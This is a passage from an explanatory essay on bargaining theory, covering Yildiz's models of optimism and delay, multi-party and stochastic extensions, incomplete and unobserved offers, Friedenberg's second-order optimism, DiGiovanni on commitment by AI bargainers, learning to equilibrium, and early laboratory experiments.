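In Rubinstein's game this disagreement can't arise, because a player's strength comes from her right to make offers, and the players take turns. *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (Yildiz, 2003) changes this rule so that the proposer is chosen at random in each round, and the players may disagree about the odds. Economists normally assume a common prior, meaning that players start from the same probabilities and differ only through the information they have received. Yildiz's players have no private information, and when they disagree, each knows the other's odds and thinks they are wrong.

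Let p₁ be the probability that player 1 assigns to being the proposer in a given round, and p₂ the probability that player 2 assigns to being the proposer himself. Yildiz measures their optimism by

y = p₁ + p₂ − 1

If they agree about the odds, y is 0. If each is 75 percent sure of being picked, y is 0.5, and if both are certain, it is 1.

Being picked to propose can represent other temporary advantages. In *Waiting to Persuade*, Yildiz gives the example of a mediator whose proposal may be close to what one side would have proposed. The two sides can disagree about which side the mediator favors even after sharing everything they know.

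### The old argument for delay

Suppose there are two rounds, the discount factor δ is 0.9, and each player is certain of making the offer in round 2. The responder in round 2 will accept anything, so each player expects to take the whole surplus then, which is worth 0.9 in round 1. A deal in round 1 would have to give each of them at least 0.9, but there is only 1 to divide. They therefore wait until round 2, when the player who makes the offer takes the whole surplus.

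The economists William Landes and Richard Posner used similar reasoning in the early 1970s to explain why lawsuits go to trial. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2010) reviews a simple version. A plaintiff who thinks she has a chance q₁ of winning an amount J, and would spend c₁ on the trial, won't settle for less than q₁J − c₁. A defendant who puts the plaintiff's chance at q₂, and would spend c₂, won't pay more than q₂J + c₂. They go to trial if q₁ − q₂ is greater than (c₁ + c₂)/J. With $100,000 at stake and costs of $10,000 each, they can't settle if the plaintiff's estimate of her chance is more than 20 percentage points higher than the defendant's.

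A bargainer who turns out to be stronger still needs the other side to accept her offer, whereas a judge can award the money without the loser's consent. This need for acceptance changes the result when the negotiation has many rounds.

### Why a longer negotiation can end sooner

Let V₁ and V₂ be the players' continuation values at the start of a round, before chance picks the proposer, and let S be their sum. Let V₁′, V₂′ and S′ be the same quantities one round later. A player who refuses to settle in this round expects δ times her value in the next, so a deal must give the two players at least δS′ in total. A deal is therefore possible only if δS′ is at most 1.

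If it is, the proposer offers the responder exactly what he would get by waiting. She keeps what she would get by waiting herself, plus the remaining 1 − δS′. Player 1 expects to be the proposer with probability p₁, so

V₁ = δV₁′ + p₁(1 − δS′)

The same equation holds for player 2. Adding the two gives

S = δS′ + (p₁ + p₂)(1 − δS′) = 1 + y(1 − δS′)

S can exceed 1 because it is the sum of the expectations of two people who disagree. If δS′ is greater than 1, they make no deal in this round, and S equals δS′.

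The table applies these equations to two players with δ = 0.9 who are each certain of making every future offer (y = 1).

| Rounds left after this one | Least the players would accept in total now | What they do | Surplus lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Agree | 0% |
| 1 | 1.8 | Wait for the last round | 10% |
| 2 | 1.62 | Wait for the last round | 19% |
| 3 | 1.458 | Wait for the last round | 27% |
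| 4 | 1.312 | Wait for the last round | 34% |
| 5 | 1.181 | Wait for the last round | 41% |
| 6 | 1.063 | Wait for the last round | 47% |
| 7 | 0.957 | Agree | 0% |
| 8 | 0.939 | Agree | 0% |
| 9 | 0.955 | Agree | 0% |

With six rounds left, each player expects to take everything in the last round, which is worth 0.531 now. These expectations add up to slightly more than the whole surplus, so the players wait and lose 47 percent of it. With seven rounds left, taking everything at the end is worth only 0.478 now to each of them. The proposer can offer the responder 0.478 and keep 0.522, so the extra round leads them to settle at once and avoid that loss.

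With eight rounds left, the players have no reason to wait, even though each is certain of being the proposer in the next round. The next proposer will have to give the responder 0.478, because the responder will be just as optimistic. Each player therefore expects to keep only 0.522 in the next round, which is worth 0.470 now, and the proposer can easily offer that. The responder's optimism makes the right to propose less valuable, so disagreement about who will have it matters less.

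If S′ is between 1 and 1/δ, the proposer's extra gain, 1 − δS′, is at most 1 − δ. S is then between 1 and 2 − δ, and 2 − δ is never more than 1/δ. With δ = 0.9, S can't exceed 1.1, and the players can agree as long as it is no more than 1.111. The same argument applies to each earlier round, so if the players would agree in some round for this reason, they would also agree in every round before it.

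This is the basis of Yildiz's immediate agreement theorem. The theorem assumes that each player regards the draws in different rounds as independent, so seeing who proposes today doesn't change the odds she assigns to who proposes tomorrow. Suppose also that y ≥ 0 in every round up to some round T, and let L be the whole number for which 1 < 2δ^L ≤ 1/δ. Then the players agree in any round before T − L − 1 that they reach without a deal. If there is no last round and y is never negative, they agree in round 1.

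For δ = 0.9, L is 6. If T is the last round, the theorem as stated guarantees agreement when at least eight rounds remain after the current one. Yildiz's proof also covers the case where seven remain, as in the table.

Optimism can still change the split. Suppose there is no last round, δ is 0.9, and each player actually has an even chance of making each offer. If both know this, each gets 0.5 on average. Suppose instead that player 1 is certain she will make every future offer, while player 2 believes the odds are even. If each knows what the other believes, she refuses anything below 0.621, and he accepts as little as 0.310. She gets 0.690 when she proposes and 0.621 when he does, for an average of 0.655. In Yildiz's model, a player's expected payoff rises with her own optimism if the other player knows about it.

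If each player is certain that he will make every future offer, the proposer gets 0.526 and the responder 0.474, as in Rubinstein's game. The responder in that game knows he will make the next offer, and a responder who only believes this refuses the same offers.

Yildiz also considered other kinds of optimism. If the players disagree only about the risk of breakdown, they settle at once, as before, however few rounds there are. But optimism about outside options can still prevent a deal. Suppose each player is certain that in the next round she alone will have an outside offer worth 0.6. With δ = 0.9, each needs at least 0.54 to settle now, so they can't agree, even if many rounds remain. A player can take an outside offer without the other's consent, so the other's optimism doesn't reduce its value to her.

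### Deadlines

Negotiators often settle just before a deadline, a pattern that economists call the deadline effect. In the table it occurs whenever one to six rounds remain after the current one. More generally, the players wait k rounds for the last one if their optimism about who will propose in it satisfies

y > (1 − δ^k) / δ^k

The right-hand side is the surplus lost by waiting, as a fraction of what the surplus will be worth after the wait. With δ = 0.9, y must be above 0.11 for the players to wait at all. Two players who are each 55 percent sure of being picked never wait. If each is 75 percent sure, they wait up to three rounds and lose up to 27 percent of the surplus.

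Both players know from the start that they will waste this time, and both would prefer a different arrangement. Suppose each is certain of being picked as proposer and six rounds remain after the current one. Each values the wait at 0.531. A contract that gave the whole surplus to the next round's proposer would be worth 0.9 to each of them, but the players can propose only a division of the surplus, so they can't make this contract. Yildiz uses such a contract to show that the delay is inefficient even by the players' own beliefs.

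A sudden loss of optimism works like a deadline. If both players know that neither will expect to make an offer after round 7, they treat round 7 as the last. Yildiz also proved that players settle at once if y doesn't fall by more than (1 − δ)/δ between consecutive rounds for a long enough time. With δ = 0.9, this allows a fall of about 0.11 per round.

This explanation of last-minute deals depends on everyone knowing exactly when the last round will be. Simsek and Yildiz (2016), in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, point out that uncertain deadlines are common. If the deadline may arrive at any moment and offers come quickly, refusing one offer carries only a small risk, so the proposer can't demand much. Nobody then gains much by waiting to become the proposer, and the delay disappears. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* offers a possible explanation other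 than optimism, attributing deals made just before trial to bargainers who lose track of time.

### Waiting to persuade the other side

In the immediate agreement theorem, a player who is certain of being picked to make an offer stays certain even after she has not been picked ten times in a row. In *Waiting to Persuade*, Yildiz instead lets the players learn from who gets picked.

Suppose each player starts out as if she had already been picked in eight of ten draws. Each then puts her chance of being picked in any future round at 80 percent, and y is 0.6. If each player is picked in five of the next ten rounds, each has, by her own count, been picked in 13 of 20 draws. Both estimates therefore fall to 65 percent, and y falls to 0.3.

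Player 1 has a new reason to wait. She expects chance to favour her in the coming rounds, and she thinks player 2 will notice, become less optimistic about his own prospects and accept less. He likewise expects her to become less optimistic and accept less.

Yildiz proved that these players refuse every offer until a particular round and agree when they reach it. Both can work out at the start which round that will be, and it doesn't depend on who is randomly picked to make offers before then. The terms depend on those picks, since a player who has been picked often can demand more. Each expects to be that player, so they can't agree on the terms in advance.

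The players settle when learning has become too slow to justify further waiting. In a corrected version of the result, the settlement date falls between the point where y is dropping by 2(1 − δ)/δ per round and the point where it is dropping by half as much. If δ is 0.99 in the example above, the players must settle after roughly 7 to 14 refusals. Solving Yildiz's equations gives 11 refusals, by which time the surplus has shrunk by about 10 percent and y is still 0.29. It would take 584 rounds for y to fall too low to delay a deal in any version of the game.

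If δ is 0.9, the same two players settle at once because delay reduces the value of a deal too much. They also settle at once with δ = 0.99 if their 80 percent estimates are as firm as if they rested on a hundred earlier draws instead of ten. Neither player then expects to change the other's mind soon enough to make waiting worthwhile. A stubborn pair may therefore reach a deal sooner than an open-minded pair that starts with the same estimates.

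In his 2010 survey, Yildiz estimates that this kind of delay can waste about 17 percent of the surplus. The bounds on the settlement date imply that the largest possible loss is between about 12 and 22 percent. Players can lose more, nearly half the surplus, by waiting for a deadline.

In John Thanassoulis's model, which the survey also describes, a seller and a buyer disagree about whether a second buyer exists. If one turns up, competition will drive the price up until the seller gets the whole surplus. The longer none turns up, the less likely both think it is that one exists, and they settle once their estimates are close enough. A seller who is almost certain that there is a second buyer may get a deal sooner than one who is only hopeful, because her estimate would fall so slowly that the buyer gives in. Yasutora Watanabe fitted a model of optimism and learning to malpractice lawsuits.

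### Several parties

Yildiz's theorem applies to two players. In *Waiting to settle*, Ali (2006) found that when three or more parties must all consent, lasting optimism can delay agreement even in very long games.

In Ali's example there are five rounds, δ is 0.57, and each of three players is certain of making every future offer.

1. In round 5, each player expects to take everything.
2. In round 4, each therefore wants 0.57. The three claims add up to 1.71, so there is no deal.
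3. In round 3, each will settle for 0.325, since the next deal is two rounds away. The proposer pays the other two and keeps 0.350.
4. In round 2, each expects to keep that 0.350 in the next round, which is worth only 0.2 now. The proposer pays the other two 0.2 each and keeps 0.6.
5. In round 1, each expects to keep the 0.6 in round 2, which is worth 0.342 now. The three claims add up to 1.03, so there is no deal.

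The players settle in round 2 and lose 43 percent of the surplus. They would also agree in round 3 if they reached it, but the proposer would gain little in that round, so the players would accept a small share in round 2. This makes the proposer's gain in round 2 large, and everyone waits for it.

The equation for S shows why this needs a third player. When the parties agree, S = 1 + y − δyS′, so a change in S′ moves S by δy times as much in the opposite direction. With two players, y can't be more than 1, so δy is below 1 and the swings die out as one works backwards from the last round. With three players who are certain of being picked, y is 2. In Ali's example δy is 1.14, so the swings grow until the claims exceed the surplus again. When Ali extends the example to 51 rounds, the parties also begin by refusing, and rounds in which they would settle alternate with rounds in which they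 can't for most of the game.

Ali calculated the delay for games of about 50 rounds in which each party is 90 percent sure of being picked. With three parties and δ = 0.9, they wait one round and lose 10 percent. With seven parties and δ = 0.8, they wait three rounds and lose 49 percent.

A majority rule makes such delays less likely, because a party that demands too much may be left out of the deal. If a deal needs the support of only three of five parties, including the proposer, long games can begin with a delay only if δy is above 2, compared with 1 under unanimity.

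### A surplus that changes size

Two players can also delay inefficiently if the surplus may grow. *Optimism, Delay and (In)Efficiency in a Stochastic Model of Bargaining* (Ortner, 2012) gives an example in which a small surplus can become permanently larger. Suppose it is worth 0.84 now and has an even chance of rising to 1 in each round. With δ = 0.9, waiting for the increase is worth 0.818, so a single owner would take the 0.84.

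If two players are each certain of making every future offer, they wait for the surplus to grow to 1. Each expects to be the proposer then and keep 0.526. Discounting for the time this may take, each wants 0.431 now, and the total of 0.861 is more than the current surplus. Unlike the players in the immediate agreement theorem, they delay because the proposer's advantage will apply to a larger surplus than the one they could divide today.

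### Why shorter rounds remove most of these delays

Ali and Ortner both found that the losses in their models vanish as offers become more frequent. As in Rubinstein's game, who proposes hardly matters when the wait between offers is very short, so the players have little to be optimistic about.

In Ortner's example, the players want 2/(1 + δ) times what waiting is really worth. This is 5.3 percent too much when δ is 0.9, but only 0.5 percent too much if the rounds are short enough for δ to be 0.99. For three parties who are each certain of being picked, Ali's limit on the loss in a long game is just under 2 percent when δ is 0.99 and about 0.2 percent when it is 0.999.

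Ortner describes two exceptions in which the delay can survive. In the first, the large surplus is available only for an instant, so whoever is proposing at that moment has a real advantage. In the second, a player who gains the right to propose tends to keep it, so refusing her offer doesn't end her advantage, however short the rounds are.

Simsek and Yildiz build their model on this kind of lasting power. The players know their current bargaining power, which changes only when something important happens, such as an election. Suppose Ann and Bob each expect to have three quarters of the bargaining power after the election and to keep it. If a dollar after the election is worth more than 67 cents today, each expects waiting to be worth more than half of today's surplus, so they make no deal until the election is over. They then divide the surplus in the winner's favour.

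This model also produces a deadline effect when the deadline is uncertain. Suppose both players discount at 10 percent a year, an important event happens about once a year, and each expects to have three quarters of the bargaining power after it. From a certain date on, the talks may end at any moment, on average within a month. By Simsek and Yildiz's formula, the players refuse to settle during the 3.6 years before that date, even if they can make offers continuously. They lose about 30 percent of the surplus if they start bargaining at the beginning of this period, but settle at once if they start earlier.

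Players can also wait to persuade each other when rounds are short, provided that learning takes real time. Suppose y starts at 0.6 and takes three years to halve, and both players discount at 5 percent a year. By the corrected bounds, they then settle after 1.2 to 3 years, however quickly they can make offers. If y takes 12 years or more to halve, they settle at once.

### What the players predict correctly

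Yildiz's players are optimistic about who will propose, but they correctly predict which offers will be accepted. In the table, when seven rounds remain, both know that the responder will accept 0.478 and refuse 0.47. By contrast, the confident player 2 who demanded 0.663 when player 1's limit was 0.526 knew that it was his turn to propose but misjudged her answer.

Player 1's refusal made him less confident, but in Yildiz's game both players expect every refusal, so they learn nothing from one. They can learn only from the draws, and only if they think one draw is evidence about the next.

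Immediate agreement also depends on each player knowing how optimistic the other is. Yildiz gives an example in which player 1 is certain of making every future offer. Player 2 probably agrees with her, but he may instead be certain of making the offer in the next round. With δ = 0.9, he accepts an offer of nothing if he agrees with her, but refuses anything below 0.09 if he is optimistic. If player 1 thinks there is more than a 91 percent chance that he agrees with her, she offers nothing, and an optimistic player 2 refuses. Yildiz's survey cites evidence that people recognise self-serving forecasts in others but not in themselves, which fits the assumption of open disagreement surprisingly well.

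In the model, people who disagree strongly about a mediator or an election still predict each other's replies perfectly. Yildiz acknowledges this tension, since whatever makes people too hopeful about outside events could also make them too hopeful about their opponent. He argues that the model's predictions don't require the players to begin with correct beliefs about each other's strategies. They can rule out every outcome except the predicted one by repeatedly eliminating choices no rational player would make, as in Manea's proof for Rubinstein's game.

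This defence requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. According to *Waiting to Persuade*, k steps of such reasoning, applied to the next k rounds, determine each player's payoff to within δ^k. With δ = 0.9, twenty steps still leave a margin of 0.12 on either side, ample room for uncertainty about the other player's strategy.

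## Whether rational bargainers can be wrong about acceptance

In an earlier example, player 2 refused 0.474 because he wrongly expected player 1 to accept his demand for 0.663. Game theorists disagree about whether a rational player could make this mistake. In the standard theory with full information he couldn't, because players in equilibrium forecast each other's replies exactly. On a second view, he may not know player 1's preferences but does know the odds, so player 1 can refuse his demand even though he judged the chance of acceptance correctly. On a third view, he can be wrong, because being rational doesn't guarantee that he forecasts another person correctly.

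### Strategies as beliefs

In the standard theory, player 2's strategy is both his plan and player 1's expectation of what he would do, as Binmore and colleagues also remark. This leaves no way to describe a player 1 whose expectation is wrong. Accurate forecasting is part of the definition of equilibrium, so the players don't have to learn it by studying each other.

Some economists also assume that past refusals teach the players nothing, which Binmore and colleagues find hard to justify. Rubinstein's 1982 theorem doesn't need this assumption, but in Shaked's three-player example it reduces the many equilibria to a single split. With δ = 0.9, the shares are 0.369, 0.332 and 0.299.

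Yildiz defends exact forecasts by arguing that players could work them out by reasoning about each other. Binmore and colleagues describe similar, earlier work by Binmore and Herrero, in which alternating-offer games still have a single outcome if the players can rely on each other never to take an action worth less than they could guarantee themselves. But players who forecast this well and discount in the ordinary way settle at once, so the defence doesn't help explain why real bargainers refuse offers.

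### Not knowing how impatient the other side is

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 12 Bargaining* describes incomplete information as a leading explanation for delay. In Rubinstein's (1985) *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information About Time Preferences*, player 2 is one of two types, and player 1 doesn't know which. Both players know the probability player 1 assigns to each type, so they share a common prior.

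Binmore and colleagues present a version with fixed costs of delay. Suppose player 1 loses 0.02 each round, while player 2 loses 0.06 if he is impatient or 0.01 if he is patient. By the earlier result for fixed costs, player 1 would get the whole surplus if she knew he was impatient, but only 0.01 if she knew he was patient.

If she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that he is impatient, she demands everything. An impatient player 2 accepts, while a patient one refuses and offers her 0.94 in round 2, which she accepts. The patient type keeps 0.06. The impatient type would lose exactly that much from a round of delay, so he gains nothing by copying the patient type. The patient type loses only 0.01 by waiting and ends up with 0.05. If he tried to keep 0.08, the impatient type would want to do the same, and player 1 couldn't tell from the offer which type she was facing.

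Economists call this screening, because player 1's demand separates the two types. The outcome depends heavily on her initial belief.

| Player 1's belief that player 2 is impatient | Her opening demand | Impatient player 2 | Patient player 2 | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | Accepts | Refuses, then offers her 0.94 | 0.968 |
| 45% | 0.06 | Accepts | Refuses, then offers her 0 | 0.016 |
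| 30% | 0.01 | Accepts | Accepts | 0.01 |

Her expected payoff jumps from 0.019 to 0.961 when her estimate of the chance that the other player is impatient rises from 49 to 51 percent. If she asks for up to 0.04 more than a demand both types would accept, the impatient type still accepts, because refusing would improve his terms by too little to cover the cost of waiting. The patient type refuses and offers her 0.02 less than the original demand, and the delay costs her another 0.02. She therefore gains up to 0.04 if he is impatient and loses 0.04 if he is patient. Above 50 percent, asking for more is worth the risk from any starting point, so she ends up demanding everything. Below 50 percent it isn't, and she gets little more than she would from a player she knew to be patient.

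If player 1 demands everything and believes the chance of acceptance is 60 percent, she expects player 2 to refuse four times in ten. Refusals at that rate don't show that her belief was wrong.

Changing the rules of bargaining wouldn't remove all such failures. Binmore and colleagues describe a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite about a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation. If the possible valuations overlap, no voluntary procedure can guarantee a sale whenever one would benefit both. Suppose each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Even under the procedure with the largest average gains, they trade only if the buyer values the object at least 0.25 more than the seller does. In one such procedure, both name a price at the same time, and they trade at the average if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. A seller who values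 the object at 0.5 asks for 0.583, and only a buyer who values it at 0.75 or more will bid that much. The seller knows that she may lose a buyer who would have paid 0.55.

### What a surprising counter-offer reveals

In these models, player 1 updates her belief by the laws of probability whenever player 2 does something she thought possible. If he makes a counter-offer that neither type was supposed to make, those laws don't determine her new belief, so the theorist has to specify it.

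Binmore and colleagues show how much the outcome depends on that decision. If player 1 takes any unexpected counter-offer as proof that player 2 is impatient and then insists on the whole surplus, player 2 won't risk making one. With the costs above and at most a 50 percent chance that player 2 is impatient, any opening demand from 0.02 to 0.97 can then be part of an equilibrium in which both types of player 2 accept.

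Similar expectations can prolong a dispute. Suppose both players expect that whoever softens their demand early will get only about 0.1. They can then both demand everything for six rounds and agree on an even split in the seventh. By then an impatient player 2 has lost 0.36 to the delay, and player 1 has learned nothing about his type. Shorter rounds don't solve the problem, because the players hold out for more of them.

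Rubinstein obtained the results in the table by restricting what player 1 may conclude from a counter-offer. If only the patient type could gain from making it, she must infer that player 2 is patient. This restriction seems sensible, but Binmore and colleagues think it is premature to recommend any such restriction for general use, because the theory of surprises has no firm foundation.

Gul and Sonnenschein instead required, among other things, that player 2 behave the same way as long as player 1's belief about him stays the same. They concluded that delay almost disappears when offers come quickly. Binmore and colleagues aren't persuaded, because that requirement again makes players ignore much of what has happened.

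Anat Admati and Motty Perry found a delay that persists even when players can make offers quickly. In their model, player 2 chooses how long to wait before making a counter-offer. In the example with a 60 percent chance of impatience, the patient type waits for the equivalent of almost 17 rounds and then takes the whole surplus. Waiting proves that he is patient, because it lowers his payoff by only 0.17 but would leave the impatient type with nothing.

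Binmore and colleagues suspect that doubts about an opponent's rationality matter at least as much as doubts about their tastes. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul add players to Rubinstein's game who refuse to change their demands. An ordinary player can then gain by pretending to be one of them, and each side waits for the other to give in. When both can make offers frequently, the only equilibrium includes delay.

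### Offers that the other side cannot see clearly

Refusals can be unavoidable even when the players know each other's preferences. Wolitzky (2023), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, studies offers that the responder can't observe exactly. For example, a factory chooses how much to pollute, and a regulator with imperfect measurements decides whether to close it. In another example, a country builds on a disputed island, and a rival has to judge whether the buildings are military.

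In the simplest version, a claimant takes a share of a surplus of 1. She can take more than 1, which would leave the responder worse off than no deal. He sees only an imprecise signal of what she took, then accepts or refuses. If he refuses, both get 0.

In equilibrium, he can't always accept, because she would then take more than 1 and he would do better to refuse. She can't take less than 1, because he would then accept whatever the signal was, and she would want to take more. In any equilibrium with some chance of a deal, she therefore takes exactly 1, and he gets 0 whether he accepts or not. In the equilibrium with the most deals, he refuses whenever the signal is above a certain level, which deters her from taking more than 1.

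If the errors in the signal are normally distributed, Wolitzky's formula gives an acceptance rate of about 95 percent when the standard deviation is 0.1, 70 percent when it is 0.5 and 38 percent when it is 1. Both players could gain if the proposer took slightly less and proved it. Her claim alone wouldn't convince the responder, since the proposer could say the same after taking more.

The responder correctly expects the proposer to take exactly 1, and she correctly expects him to refuse some of the time. Her belief about whether he will accept is therefore accurate, but it is a probability strictly between 0 and 1, even though each player knows the other's preferences.

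Wolitzky also lets the players take turns making offers. Suppose δ = 0.9, and each of player 1's offers has a 20 percent chance of failing while player 2's offers always succeed. Player 1 can then demand only 0.441 when she proposes, instead of 0.526, and player 2 can demand 0.621 when he proposes. When offers fail because both sides' signals are imprecise, with a standard deviation of 1, fewer than 10 percent of offers succeed, compared with 38 percent in the game with a single offer. A player does better in this model when the other side sees her offers clearly and she sees theirs poorly. Wolitzky suggests that a firm may therefore benefit from skilled lawyers and a chief executive who is too busy to study counter-offers.

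Experience doesn't necessarily reduce these refusals. A seller who keeps dealing with the same buyer can learn how much he values her goods. But if every offer comes with a new error, the players can keep refusing each other at the same rate indefinitely.

### Uncertainty about the other side's plans

Friedenberg removes both of these sources of uncertainty. Her players know each other's payoffs, see every offer and correctly predict what will happen unless someone does something surprising. They are uncertain only about what would follow a surprise. They are also rational, and each keeps believing that the other is rational as long as the other's behaviour is consistent with that belief.

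Friedenberg found that such players may still agree late because of what she calls second-order optimism. A player may hold back a good early offer for fear of making the other side more optimistic about later rounds.

In an invented example with δ = 0.9, both players expect to split the surplus evenly in round 2, which is worth 0.45 to each in round 1. Player 1 could propose an even split immediately, but she thinks this would make player 2 expect 0.65 in round 2, worth 0.585 to him now, so he would refuse. Offering him 0.585 would leave her 0.415, less than the 0.45 she expects from waiting. She therefore makes a poor offer that both expect him to refuse, he refuses it, and they split evenly in round 2. Each loses 0.05 compared with an even split in round 1, and she never finds out whether he would have accepted one.

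An earlier example with equal fixed costs worked similarly, because both players would have treated an early even split as a sign of weakness. But their behaviour after the surprise had to be an equilibrium too. Friedenberg's player 2 only has to react in a way that a rational player could justify, and his expectations after the surprise may be wrong.

The supplement to her paper analyses how far careful reasoning can remove such fears in a three-round game. If δ = 0.9 and each player considers a wide enough range of beliefs possible, the players can reason as follows.

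1. A rational player 2 accepts any positive share in round 3, and any share above 0.9 in round 1.
2. Player 1 expects this, so she would demand everything in round 3 and refuse anything below 0.9 in round 2.
3. Player 2 expects that, so he would ask for exactly 0.1 in round 2 and accept anything above 0.09 in round 1.
4. Player 1 therefore offers 0.09 and keeps 0.91.

Backward induction predicts agreement without delay. Friedenberg concludes that delay in the three-round game depends partly on each player assuming that the other doesn't hold certain beliefs. If player 1 then makes an offer that none of the remaining beliefs would justify, player 2 may decide that player 1 is less sophisticated than he thought, and he can expect almost anything from her. Friedenberg cautions that nobody knows whether a model with all the beliefs this argument requires exists.

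*Why negotiations fail* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2014) quotes her as saying that a person "may get stuck with a set of beliefs" about someone else, for whatever reason. This remark doesn't specify where the beliefs come from, which matters because the result depends on them.

Friedenberg argues against assuming private information because unions, legislators and neighbouring countries often bargain with the same people for years. A union that has seen a firm concede knows the firm was able to, so it can be unsure again only if it thinks the firm has since become less able to concede. Preferences do change, for instance when a union gives its leader new incentives, but Friedenberg replies that parties in a long relationship presumably try to learn about such changes.

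### Reasons not to find out

A bargainer may also prefer to remain uncertain. DiGiovanni (2026) argues this in *Taboo “equilibrium”* about advanced AI systems that can credibly commit to conditional rules. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni gives an example in which Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob would eventually accept, and otherwise insists on at least half.

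Bob could avoid a clash by finding out what Alice has committed to before he commits himself. But Alice can commit to asking for more if he looks, because someone who looks first is probably prepared to give way. Suppose looking would get Bob 0.3 for certain, while committing to demand 0.5 without looking would get him 0.5 if Alice's demand is compatible with his and nothing if it isn't. He should not look if he thinks their demands are more than 60 percent likely to be compatible. If Alice is just as hopeful and commits to demanding 0.6, they both get nothing.

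Bob could instead commit to lowering his demand whenever the two demands clash, but this would give Alice a reason to demand more from anyone with such a rule. They might also hope to choose compatible demands because they reason in the same way. DiGiovanni doubts that this is guaranteed, since two bargainers can accept the same theory of rational choice and still interpret the situation differently.

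*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that a conflict both sides regret afterwards may still have been worth risking, given what they knew beforehand. This answers the objection that rational bargainers should avoid a clash because it is bad for both.

DiGiovanni doesn't claim that clashes are inevitable, but argues that a bargainer who learned enough about the other side to make a Nash equilibrium a realistic prediction might get a worse deal as a result. Models with private information don't solve this problem, because people choose their commitments strategically but not their private information. DiGiovanni therefore recommends asking directly what each bargainer might believe, and why, before working out what they would do. DiGiovanni quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who compares other people's actions to "chance events, natural disasters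 and acts of God", about which a person simply has beliefs.

This argument depends on Alice being able to make binding commitments. If she couldn't, Bob would have less to fear from looking, since he could ignore any threat she wouldn't want to carry out. Binmore and colleagues doubt that people can often make such commitments, so the argument may apply to few human negotiations even if DiGiovanni is right about future AI systems.

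### What experience can teach

Defenders of equilibrium can reply that rational players learn. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players who repeat a game forever. Each player starts with a private belief about the other's strategy, plays a best reply to it and updates it by the laws of probability. If each belief contains "a grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategy the other is actually using, the players eventually predict each other accurately and play a Nash equilibrium.

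A player whose beliefs contain even a small grain of truth can quickly become confident in the correct theory. Suppose player 2 gives a 1 percent chance to the correct theory of player 1's behaviour, which predicts all her moves, and a 99 percent chance to a wrong theory, under which each move she makes had a probability of one half. After ten moves, he is 91 percent sure of the correct theory. If he had given it no chance at the start, he would still give it none, however many moves he saw.

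A player can easily leave out the right strategy because there are so many possible ones. *Fixed points in mortal population games* describes the requirement as very strict and says that learning fails without it. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*, Sandroni (2000) looked for the weakest sufficient requirement. His conditions are also necessary, so players whose beliefs violate them have no guarantee of reaching equilibrium, however long they play.

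Two players could learn to predict each other perfectly and still not reach Rubinstein's split. Every split is a Nash equilibrium in his bargaining game, so they could keep dividing the surplus 0.8 to 0.2. They would also learn only about offers that someone makes. If player 1 never offers an even split, they can only guess how player 2 would respond to one.

This helps explain how Friedenberg's players can know each other well and still be uncertain. A firm and a union may correctly predict how their usual negotiations will go, but they don't learn from those negotiations what would happen if one side did something unexpected.

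DiGiovanni has a different reply to Kalai and Lehrer. People's past choices depended on what they then believed about others, and those beliefs may have changed since. The stakes may also have been much lower. For example, a supplier who conceded on fifty small orders may not concede when the whole contract is at risk.

However, if experience doesn't determine beliefs, a theorist can choose whichever beliefs fit the outcome. As the earlier examples showed, a player who is hopeful enough can justify refusing almost any offer, so a theory that allows any belief rules out almost no refusals.

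Friedenberg partly answers this objection by allowing uncertainty only after surprises and requiring her players to reason carefully about each other. DiGiovanni suggests looking for reasons why bargainers would hold particular beliefs, for example, that some demands are more obvious than others. Neither answer leads to a unique prediction. But models with private information have a similar weakness, since they can support almost any opening demand if the theorist can freely choose what player 1 infers from a surprise.

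The dispute is therefore largely about whether bargainers have enough experience to form accurate beliefs before they commit themselves. A stallholder who sells hundreds of similar rugs a year can try different prices and count how many buyers accept each one. She will still misjudge individual buyers, but a model that assumes she knows the correct odds of acceptance will probably describe her well. Two countries negotiating after their first war have no such record, and each may commit itself before it learns much about the other. The economist David Pearce, whom DiGiovanni quotes, gave nuclear war between superpowers as an example of a situation without precedents. In such situations, each side may choose the best reply to a strategy that the other isn't using.

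## Laboratory experiments with people

Economists began testing alternating offers in the laboratory shortly after Rubinstein's 1982 paper. Pairs of subjects bargain over real money, and each refusal shrinks the sum or costs them a fee. The experimenter sets the discount factors or fees, so the theory usually gives an exact prediction. However, the experimenter can't control what subjects care about besides money or what each expects the other to accept.

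### Games with a last round

The debate started with the ultimatum game, which has only one round. In 1982, Werner Güth and colleagues asked subjects to divide 4 or 10 German marks in this game, where in theory the responder gets next to nothing. Falk reports in *Bargaining experiments* that proposers offered 37 percent on average, and that the most common offer was half. When the subjects played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32 percent and responders refused 5 of 21 offers.

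Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1985) thought it was too early to conclude that game theory can't predict bargaining. They added a second round, so that if player 2 refused player 1's proposed division of 100 pence, player 2 could propose a division of the remaining 25 pence. Player 2 could then take nearly all of it, so player 1 should offer 25 pence at the start. In the first game, the most common offer was 50 pence, and responders refused 15 percent of offers. The former responders then became proposers, without knowing that there was nobody on the other side, and their most common offer was 25 pence. Having just responded to an offer may give someone a better idea of what a responder will accept.

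Falk raises three problems with this result. The instructions told subjects, in capital letters, that they would be doing the experimenters a favour by maximising their winnings. Exchanging roles may have made a greedy offer seem fairer. A split of 75 to 25 is much less lopsided than the one predicted for the ultimatum game, so subjects may have found it easier to accept.

Güth and Tietz (1988) tested the last explanation with two-round games over 5, 15 or 35 marks, in which the theory predicts very unequal splits.

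| Discount factor | Predicted offer to player 2 | Average offer, first game | Average offer, second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 24% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 30% | 41% |

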